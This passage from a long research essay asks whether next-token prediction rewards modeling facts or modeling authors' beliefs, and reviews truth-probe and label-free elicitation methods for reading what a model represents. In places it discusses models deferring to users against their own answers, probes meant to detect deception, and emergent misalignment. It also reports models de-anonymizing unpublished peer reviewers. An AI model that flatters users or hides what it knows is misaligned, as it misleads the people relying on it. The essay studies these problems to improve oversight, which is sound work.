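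Training on more text could not recover all 75 bits in the central case either, because some of the facts concern events that happened after the training data ended, or details that no other page mentions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' best estimate is that all possible improvements to DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base together, including better reasoning and better guesses about the author, would reduce the loss by only about 110 bits per thousand tokens.

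## Whether better prediction shifts the reward toward modeling the world

In the central estimate for a very strong model, knowing everything about the author would lower the loss about eight times as much as knowing the facts. But several writers have argued that models depend more on the world as they improve, because they learn the easy patterns first and what remains requires understanding.

A modest version of this idea is that a good predictor has to model both the world and the people who write about it. The chess models that tracked both the board and the players' skill are good evidence for this. A stronger version, the shift claim, is that as loss falls, a growing share of each further reduction comes from modeling facts rather than from modeling authors' beliefs and habits.

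### What the shift claim requires

Suppose a model could still cut its loss by 40 bits per thousand tokens by learning facts and by 80 bits by learning about authors. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in scale removes 20% of the remaining loss from facts and 40% of that from authors. The last column shows the results with these two rates swapped.

| Tenfold increase | Bits saved through facts | Bits saved through authors | Facts' share | Facts' share, rates swapped |
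|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.0 | 32.0 | 20% | 50% |
| 2nd | 6.4 | 19.2 | 25% | 43% |
| 3rd | 5.1 | 11.5 | 31% | 36% |
| 4th | 4.1 | 6.9 | 37% | 30% |
| 5th | 3.3 | 4.1 | 44% | 24% |
| 6th | 2.6 | 2.5 | 51% | 19% |

The facts' share grows in this example because the model learns facts more slowly. More generally, if the remaining loss is c₁N^(−α) for facts and c₂N^(−β) for authors, where N is the scale, the ratio of the two gains is

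(αc₁ / βc₂) · N^(β−α),

which grows only if β is larger than α. The shift claim is therefore true only if models run out of things to learn about authors sooner than they run out of facts.

Even then, models would not stop modeling beliefs. After the sixth increase in the table, facts account for half of the new savings, but the model has saved 76 bits in total by modeling authors and 30 by learning facts. If it stopped modeling authors, its loss would rise by those 76 bits.

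### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) gives the best-known argument that prediction can lead beyond human abilities. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, for example, 83 by 97 to get 8,051, but a predictor sees 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. If the primes are random picks from the 25 below 100, factoring the product saves about 8.3 bits per line compared with ignoring it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this with large primes, but the example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

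News reports and the results sections discussed earlier have the same property. Writers also have more time than a model. Someone may spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, while a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps.

These examples refute the idea that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. They don't establish that better prediction shifts the reward toward modeling the world, because the same argument applies to modeling authors. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person who is asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that has read the speaker's whole social media history and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Because of what it knows about the speaker, its loss would be only 2.3 bits on a word that almost nobody could have guessed.

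Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He gave the example of people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, which he said a model could deduce from text. In another interview with Patel in 2025, he described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". The reality behind a forum post about seeing the Great Wall of China from the Moon includes the poster's false belief, so Sutskever's argument supports the modest version better than the shift claim.

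Gwern Branwen's essay *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) comes closer to claiming that better prediction shifts the reward toward modeling the world. It tracks a model's prediction error during training, in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits, and using letter frequencies lowers it to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. Later improvements each reduce the error very little. Guessing randomly between "he" and "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character, and failing to track that someone in the story has died adds less than 0.0001. Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because they require causal reasoning and common sense, and that a model will arrive at the truth "because truth is one and error many".

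That last phrase is correct when errors are scattered. But when people share a misconception, there is also only one error, and Krestnikov's models showed no preference for the truth when the false solutions followed a consistent rule. Branwen's examples of what models learn last also include following a dozen schemers at a dinner party, which requires knowing what each guest believes. The last bits that models learn to predict may well be the deepest without being mostly about facts.

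### One world behind many texts

Another argument for this shift is that many authors write about the same world, so learning that world once is easier for a model than learning each author's statements separately. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on experience with training models, suggests that very large data sets favor this because they may describe a concept hundreds of times in slightly different ways, which makes the shared structure easier to learn than each description. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives a human parallel. Children learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is".

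Shared structure can be false, however. Thousands of horoscopes describe the same zodiac, and learning its rules saves bits on all of them.

Scale also affects the economy argument in conflicting ways. A larger collection of text can make the truth worth storing, as with the latitudes in the earlier example of a thousand cities. But it also makes more misconceptions worth storing, and these need far fewer mentions to be worth it. More parameters reduce the need to economize, since a large model has room for the latitudes, the rule people use to guess them and a list of popular mistakes. Economy is therefore a good reason to expect a language model to model the world, but a weak reason to expect that modeling the world will account for a growing share of the improvement in prediction.

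*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* also describes a tendency in the opposite direction. A model trained on raw web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before any difficult mathematics. In weak models, better prediction of web text goes along with better math, but this link becomes much weaker as models grow. Good models often predict a hard math problem more accurately than a personal blog, whose author goes off on tangents and names friends that no other page mentions.

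### What limited models can afford to learn

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's post. He agrees that predicting text can require more than human ability, but he rejects the conclusion that the task is harder than being a human. Brains also try to predict sensory input, and the difficulty of doing that perfectly is just as unlimited. He thinks the important question is how a system divides its limited resources. We can infer little about what a particular model will learn from the fact that predicting some text would take superhuman ability.

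Kulveit applies this to human error, arguing that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produces it. Predicting random errors is more like predicting lottery numbers, and he expects that a model would devote little capacity to words like "mongo".

If he is right, some facts about authors are too hard for a model to learn, which supports the claim that better prediction shifts the reward toward modeling the world. But some facts about the world, such as the factors of large numbers, are also too hard to learn. And systematic errors, including shared misconceptions, are among the easiest things for a model to learn about people.

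Many facts also save too few bits to be worth learning. If the year is already known, storing a person's birthday takes about 8.5 bits and saves about 8.5 bits each time the birthday appears, so storing one that appears only once saves nothing overall.

Modeling shared misconceptions, such as the one about Rome and New York, still improves prediction at any scale. A better predictor may recognize which authors will get the answer wrong, and then it gives the wrong answer an even higher probability for those authors.

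### Reaching facts by way of people

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects even a modest version of the claim that better prediction rewards modeling the world. He told Patel in 2025 that language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but not what will happen. Weather tables, program output and news reports are counterexamples, because their text depends on what happened. Sutton's objection is stronger for opinions and for explanations that nobody has checked.

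Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that the choice between calling the result a model of the world or a model of humans is largely semantic. He cares whether it helps a system learn from real outcomes later. That standard may be enough for someone building a useful assistant, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to read facts from a model's activations.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the SmartVault example, proposed a way to test the distinction. In his comment on Yudkowsky's post, he asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. A tester can ask a model for the outcome of a news story directly, or have it predict how a person would reason step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.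 Christiano expects each method to be better in some ways. He thinks a model that improved without limit would have almost no use for the human steps, but he expects AI to transform the world well before that point.

A model could become better at finding facts by becoming better at predicting careful people. The gain would then come from modeling both authors and the world, which complicates the claim that better prediction shifts the reward toward modeling the world.

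A commenter called titotal argued that a far more advanced model trained only on human chess games would model the psychology of players such as Magnus Carlsen, while a chess program looks for the best move. titotal expects the chess program to win easily. Tom Shlomi answered that the order of the text can change what a model learns. If the winner's name appears before the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when its side is given as the winner. This is plausible for a very strong predictor, but if every player in the data misses the same winning move, the loss does not reward the predictor for choosing it.

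### What models learn late

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* provides the best evidence on what later gains consist of. Besides the artificial task described earlier, it reports on a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including mathematics and code. The researchers recorded the loss on individual tokens throughout training and estimated when each token's loss fell most sharply.

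On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first. Mathematics and knowledge-rich text came next, followed by reasoning, questions and answers, and finally code. The model also learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that depend on distant context later than those it could predict from the last few words.

This order partly fits the claim of a shift, since general language came before specialized knowledge. But the researchers grouped tokens by kind of document, not by what helps predict them, so a date in a history book counts as book text and a programmer's choice of variable name counts as code. Distant context can also contain both facts and clues about the author.

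Experiments with models of different sizes show that facts remain hard to learn. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which introduces a family of Romanian language models, reports that as models grow, their simple grammar stops improving early, while their factual knowledge keeps improving. Scores on quiz questions rose by about 13 to 26 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, depending on the subject. They rose most in history, geography, sport and cinema, and least in science and technology.

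A model that gets better at predicting web text can learn more facts without getting better at reasoning about them. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), loss on trivia answers fell steadily along with training loss, while loss on two coding tests fell at first and then rose. Training on more tokens, mostly from the web, also improved recall much more than reasoning.

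Facts that models learn slowly are what the shift claim needs, but only if models learn about authors faster.

### Knowledge of authors keeps improving too

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can identify who wrote a text. One of their collections was 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The organizers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Each model saw one review at a time, without internet access or a list of candidates.

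| Model | Reviews whose author it named |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

On recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the account 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

The researchers also asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and which of the two had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o (2024) got both answers right 27% of the time, and GPT-5.2 (2025) 59% of the time. The best current models reach 91%. Accuracy correlated strongly with a general measure of the models' abilities (r = 0.94).

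These models are all finished assistants rather than base models, and they differ in training data and later training as well as in prediction loss. Some of their success comes from reasoning that a base model can't do before predicting the next token. With Reddit users that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to 38%. The results therefore show that models' knowledge of authors is still improving, but not how much of the fall in prediction loss comes from that improvement.

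Knowing the author's name helps an ideal predictor only a little. The reviews had 3,342 authors, so identifying one of them takes at most log₂ 3,342, or 11.7 bits. Because mutual information is symmetric, the name can save at most 11.7 bits over the whole review. The larger savings come from learning how each person writes and thinks, and from knowing plans and private circumstances that a name doesn't reveal.

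That knowledge seems to be about as hard to acquire as obscure facts. Opus 5.5 named who wrote 92% of the stories by writers it claimed to know well, but none of the 91 stories by writers it did not know. Fable 5.2 identified 79% of comments in a C++ forum but only 13% in an anthropology forum. To learn about a rarely read blogger, a model needs both capacity and enough text, just as it does to learn about a rarely mentioned village. Because there are a great many bloggers, there is no clear reason to expect models to finish learning about authors before they finish learning about villages. The claim that better prediction shifts the reward toward modeling the world remains unproven for web text whose composition stays the same.

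### A changing mix of training text

The composition of training text changes, and this may shift the balance more than scale does. Suppose that facts and calculations account for 10% of each further gain in prediction on web pages, and 80% on programs and mathematics whose results a computer has checked. Suppose also that both kinds of text yield the same total gain per token. If checked text makes up 5% of the mix, facts and calculations account for 13.5% of the gains. If it makes up 40%, they account for 38%, even though the model is no larger.

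Developers change the mix in this way because, according to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, they want models that can prove theorems and write software, which ordinary web text rarely demonstrates. They pay people to produce examples or generate them with other models. The essay attributes much of the apparent progress of small models to such data. Filtering web pages, by contrast, mostly replaces advertising with sincere writing, which can still be wrong.

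Checked text rewards accuracy mainly in fields where a computer can do the checking. A model can learn from an execution trace what a program does, but not what causes ulcers. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton goes further and calls synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. His objection seems too strong for arithmetic and programming, where the checks are exact, but it is fair for medicine or politics.

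Machine-written text that nobody has checked may have the opposite effect. An AI-text detector flagged about half of the 1,559 recent public peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected. Models trained on such pages have to predict what other models write, and they can already recognize that writing. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

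When a few models write many pages, those pages can repeat the same errors instead of containing different ones. Suppose 50 pages give the year an obscure village was founded, and any writer, human or machine, has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If 50 people worked it out independently, about ten would give various wrong years, and the right year would almost certainly be the most common answer. If all 50 pages repeat one model's answer, there is a 20% chance that they all give the same wrong year. A predictor trained on those pages then gets the lowest loss by learning that model's answer, even if it is wrong.

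Such errors could also spread between companies. Three of the models that Desai and colleagues tested named Claude as the author of at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu. This fits reports that some developers train their models on Claude's output. However, the researchers studied style and did not test whether false beliefs had spread with it.

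Later training starts from what a model learned by predicting text, so the question of what prediction rewards still matters. Patel argues that models could not have learned to win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad through reinforcement learning without first learning from human writing. One reader who reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, however, considered the question academic by 2024, because developers were already adding synthetic data and training models with human feedback.

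Comparing newer models with older ones can't settle whether better prediction shifts the reward toward modeling the world, because newer models usually have both lower loss and a different mix of training text. A fairer test would train models of several sizes on the same text. Researchers would mark which tokens depend on a fact and which depend on the author's beliefs or habits, then measure how quickly the loss on each group falls as the models get larger. They would need to include many claims that most authors get wrong, because where most authors are right, the same token often depends on both the fact and the author's beliefs.

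## Whether truth or human belief is easier to find inside a model

Because training rewards a model for representing both facts and people's beliefs, a search of its activations for the truth could find either.

### A short list of candidates

Collin Burns, who led the 2022 work on discovering latent knowledge, guessed at the time that language models might have a feature for roughly what a human would say is true, but none closer to the truth. He expected far stronger models to also have a feature for what they themselves take to be true.

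Burns starts with a prompt that lists hard questions, each followed by the correct answer. The model can answer these questions, but no human can. Burns claims that a good enough predictor will also answer the next question correctly, since whoever wrote the list evidently gets such questions right. He also claims that the model will then represent whether an answer is true, because checking the earlier answers helps it predict the later ones, just as checking a page's early claims helps it predict the rest of the page.

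The weak point is that the training text contains no such list, because no human could have written it. A model that has learned only from human authors might attribute the list to an excellent human expert and continue with what that expert would say. Burns partly allowed for this. He thought he was about 75% to 80% likely to be right, but most of that probability depended on developers being able to adjust the prompt or the training to make his claim true.

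Burns also expected truth-like features to be few. A model can often use information about whether a claim is true or whether people believe it, but seldom about whether Bill Gates believes it. If a search could list all the candidates, choosing between two would take only one more bit of information, and choosing among a thousand would take about ten. Questions whose answers humans don't know could provide that information, because a feature for human opinion should give no clear answer to them, while a feature for the model's own view should give a confident one.

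This test assumes that people know the limits of their knowledge. Most doctors in 1975 wrongly believed that stress caused ulcers, and a feature for their opinion would have indicated that answer with high confidence. The test would therefore have to use questions on which people have no opinion. If it identified the right feature on those questions, researchers could read that feature on questions where people are confidently wrong.

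### Contrast-consistent search

To find candidates, Burns and colleagues developed a label-free method called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers take a question such as "Are bats blind?", add "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" copies and all the "No" copies, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a probe that outputs a probability for each copy, p₊ and p₋, by minimizing

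(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. For the question about bats, four possible probes would have these penalties:

| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Inconsistency | Indecision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
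| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probes in the top two rows give opposite answers but have the same penalty. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any rule that sorts questions into two groups, a probe can output 1 and 0 for questions in one group and 0 and 1 for those in the other, which makes both terms of the penalty zero for every question. With ten questions, there are 1,024 ways to assign the answers, and all of them have zero penalty.

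The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations, so the researchers tested this on three language models. They trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting values.

In one experiment, researchers gave DeepMind's Chinchilla model movie reviews and tested whether a probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones. They ended half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". All the label-free methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

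The researchers then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the information about the review was still present.

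In a subtler version, the model had to identify the topic of a text, and Alice never gave her opinion of that text. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answer and the rest mostly gave the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler label-free methods usually gave the right answer.

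These results don't establish that the probes found a feature for Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, in the version with her stated opinion, a probe might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. The prompt also included the claim that everyone copies her opinion, which made it unusually important. Still, the experiments show that logical consistency isn't enough to pick out the truth.

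### Few features or many

Farquhar and colleagues also reject Burns's short list. They argue that a model predicting internet text benefits from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each of these can be consistent, so more consistency tests would not rule them out.

This is convincing about what a model can represent, but Burns's claim was about what it represents for almost every statement. Working out an astrologer's view of a tax form would rarely help a model predict text. Prompts that mention Alice make her opinion relevant, so they can't show how many such features are active in ordinary text. In Joshi and colleagues' invented arithmetic, a transformer represented both the true and the false answer whichever agent was writing, which suggests that a list would need at least two entries.

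Even a short list is useful only if we can tell which entry is right, and an entry's prominence is a poor guide. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B about the accuracy of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Nearly all the methods they tested, including some trained on labels from an easier task, produced answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The only exceptions combined many separate probes.

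Human approval was another strong distraction. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of verb tense by less than two.

Their last experiment bears on Burns's plan to identify features by their confidence. The researchers mixed solutions to math problems, which are right or wrong, with political value judgments, which have no factual answer. A good method would give confident scores to the math and uncertain scores to the politics. They measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the math, where 50% means equal confidence on both. No label-free method reached 60%, even though some ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. The mixture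 was artificial, and people hold strong opinions on political values, so a feature for human opinion might have given confident scores to both too. But Burns's test can't yet be carried out with methods that are about as confident on questions without a factual answer as on questions with one.

### Labels that predict each other

A newer label-free method does much better on common misconceptions. Burns is one of the researchers behind *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which uses a base model's predictions instead of a probe. The method assigns "true" or "false" to each claim in a set and gives the whole assignment the score

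α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ and α is a constant. The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label from all the others. The search begins with eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model considers likeliest, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

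To test the method, the researchers had the base model Llama 3 70B label answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then fine-tuned the model on those labels and measured its accuracy on new answers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the correct labels | 92.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own labels | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9% |
| Contrast-consistent search, best layer | 63.0% |

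When asked directly, the base model was right only about 60% of the time. It therefore contained a distinction between true answers and popular mistakes that it hardly used when answering ordinarily, and the method found this distinction without labels.

The researchers state that the method works only for concepts already salient to the model. To demonstrate this, they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance at finding it, because models don't already associate "better" with "about the sun".

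Salience also determines whether the search finds truth or belief, because the first part of the score is the negative of the prediction loss on the labels. Suppose a model can predict each of 2,560 labels with probability 0.9 if they follow the truth, and with probability 0.95 if they follow popular opinion. The total loss is 389 bits for the truth and 189 bits for popular opinion, so a search that worked perfectly would return the labels that follow popular opinion. On TruthfulQA the search evidently found the truth, at least with this model and this prompt. In experiments by Wen, Wu and colleagues, by contrast, base models given labeled examples switched between "is true" and "sounds true" during training.

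TruthfulQA is also a favorable case because the misconceptions it tests are famous enough that many pages correct them, and its questions had been online for years before Llama 3. The researchers point to the model's low initial score as evidence against memorization. But even if the model didn't memorize the correct answers, well-informed people also write those answers, so a feature for informed opinion would produce the same labels as a feature for the truth.

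### What an era believed

Truth probes avoid the problem of prominence by using labels, but the labels may fit more than one feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that when a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on such examples can't separate the two. In the paper's experiments, probes trained this way detected the correct answer in the middle layers, but their readings reversed in later ones. The paper recommends adding labeled examples of deception where they exist.

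Statements such as "Paris is in France" are both true and widely believed, so they can't be used to distinguish truth from human belief inside a model. Separating the two requires statements that differ in truth but not in how widely people believe them, or the reverse.

Sturgeon and colleagues used a language model to generate false statements for ten historical figures and five typical characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each set had 120 statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. One of the statements Charles Darwin would probably have believed was about the ether carrying light waves. Because all the statements are false, any difference in how a probe scores the two groups must come from something other than present-day truth.

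To make Llama 3.3 70B play each character, the researchers described the character in a prompt, placed 32 first-person biographical answers before the statement, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. They then applied a truth probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. The table gives the average change in the probe's raw score at one layer. A higher score means "more likely true".

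| Statements | Description in the prompt | Biographical answers | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, era-believed | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| False, rejected at the time | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| True, accepted at the time | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |

Playing a character lowered all the scores, but it lowered those of statements believed in the character's era least. The character's beliefs therefore had some influence on the probe's scores, but not all of the effect depended on the particular character. Biographical answers from other characters produced about three-quarters of the difference between the two kinds of false statement, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced more than a third.

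The shift toward "true" was small. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the era-believed statements by 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the person would have accepted. The model's behavior showed a similar gap between era-believed and true claims. When the researchers had it assert a claim in character and then told it that many experts disagreed, it defended era-believed claims 14% of the time and true claims 65% of the time.

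More intensive training had larger effects. Training the model on a written account of the character's worldview, and then on its own self-descriptions in character, raised the scores of era-believed statements by 0.12. The model then defended those statements 62% of the time. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general, raised the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. Training after pretraining can therefore change how a truth-like feature scores statements.

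### A separate direction for belief

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish false statements that people of an era believed from other false statements. It was right 95.2% of the time, so the activations contained much information about the difference. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (their cosine was −0.003).

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so this is less striking than it sounds. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the ordinary cosine between two probes also predicts only moderately well whether one will work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A version that gives more weight to the directions along which the activations vary most predicted this almost perfectly (R² = 0.98).

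The truth probe's scores are better evidence that it was not detecting what people of the era believed. They averaged −1.10 for false statements that were believed at the time, −0.97 for other false statements, and 0.41 for true statements that the person would have accepted.

The belief probe may have detected something simpler than belief. The instructions for generating era-believed statements asked for superseded theories and mainstream misconceptions, while the instructions for the other set also asked for invented historical events. A probe could therefore partly separate the sets by recognizing old theories. Recognizing old theories would still help a model predict old books, but it is not the same as representing what Darwin believed.

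Sturgeon and colleagues caution that truth probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief. The probe scored outdated claims, such as that the ether carries light, about the same as fabricated events, even though old books assert the former and almost no text asserts the latter. This is evidence against the idea that the probe simply tracks likelihood across all text. But the scores would fit well with likelihood in modern reference works, which reject both kinds of statement. The experiment used assistants, which have had additional training on accurate answers, so a base model might separate past and present beliefs less.

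The experiment shows that a probe can distinguish present-day truth from past beliefs. Because the researchers labeled statements true or false by modern consensus, the experiment can't show whether the probe tracks truth or that consensus. A closer test would compare today's popular misconceptions with false claims that hardly anyone believes.

### How far truth probes carry over

If a probe detects truth in general, it should work on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues tested this with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

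One of the "true" statements was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A reader would also accept that as a statement about a novel, so the model has not made a mistake. But the probes seem to detect something closer to "correct according to the relevant source" than to literal truth about the real world, which is the standard TruthfulQA uses.

The researchers asked the model questions about science and mathematics, then asked them again after introducing a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could hardly tell cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from cases in which it kept its original one.

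Probes trained on the other kinds of truth were somewhat better at detecting such switches in base models. In Llama 70B, they scored 0.74 on the base version and 0.62 on the assistant version, where 0.5 is chance. The training that turns a base model into an assistant may therefore cause it to represent deference to users less like other falsehoods.

A single probe trained on all the data sets worked on each of them, so a general direction existed, but the researchers needed labels from every kind of case to find it. This direction may also have little influence on how the model answers. Shifting the activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

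Probes also tend to do worse when a model has to work out whether a claim is true instead of recalling it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on statements about cities and on arithmetic. In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" gave almost perfectly reversed answers on negated statements, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers.

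The probes still failed in other cases. One set of statements gave the number of cities, out of five listed, that were in a certain country. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The directions also changed when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct.

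Larger models may do better. But a model usually has to work out claims that no one has written down, so these probes were weakest on the kind of claim people would most want them for.

A probe that works well can also follow a false belief the model learned from its training text. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 invented documents. The sets described the same uses of AI assistants but gave users different main motives: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just finishing a task. The researchers had fitted a truth probe to the original model using statements about cities and translations. When they applied the same probe to each copy, it rated the claims from that copy's documents as truer than the competing claims.

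At most one of the four accounts of users' main motive can be true, so the probe must have rated a false account highest in at least three of the copies. It was detecting what the documents agreed on, similar to the majority-based notion of truth in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Slocum and colleagues' planted facts had a similar effect. A widespread misconception that few pages contradict could do the same, although none of these experiments tested a misconception that a model had learned in ordinary pretraining.

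### When no human knows the answer

Researchers need to know the right answers to score a probe or a label-free method, so in all these tests the truth was something that at least some people believed or had recorded. A feature that represents what informed people think could pass the tests on ether and on common misconceptions without going beyond human knowledge. The role-play stress test has the same limit.

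Another experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* comes closer. The task is to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be the man's. Five people hired for the study were right about 60% of the time. The label-free method reached 79.7%, almost the same as fine-tuning on correct labels (80.5%). The model had evidently learned patterns that these people didn't know, and the method could extract them without their help.

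However, the bloggers themselves had reported the answers, and many other people on the web mention their own gender as they write, so prediction rewards learning directly from text how writing varies with gender. On a scientific question where every author is mistaken or silent, the model would instead have to combine evidence that no one has yet put together. Success with blog posts makes success on such questions more plausible, but it doesn't test whether a model can answer them.

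Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method might seem to work on standard tests and then fail in use without anyone noticing, because no one would have the answers needed to check it. Agreement between several methods would be weak evidence that they were right, since they could all be detecting the same prominent feature.

In practice, researchers could instead use questions that events settle later. Suppose that columnists are 90% confident in each of 20 election favorites, while everything else a model has learned implies a 60% chance for each. A feature for expert opinion would imply about 18 wins, and a feature for the model's own estimate about 12. Researchers could record both readings before the votes and compare them with the results. This would test whether a readout can go beyond what people believed at the time, but only on questions that people eventually answer. If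 two features gave different answers about a claim that no one can ever check, even indirectly, no experiment could determine which was right.
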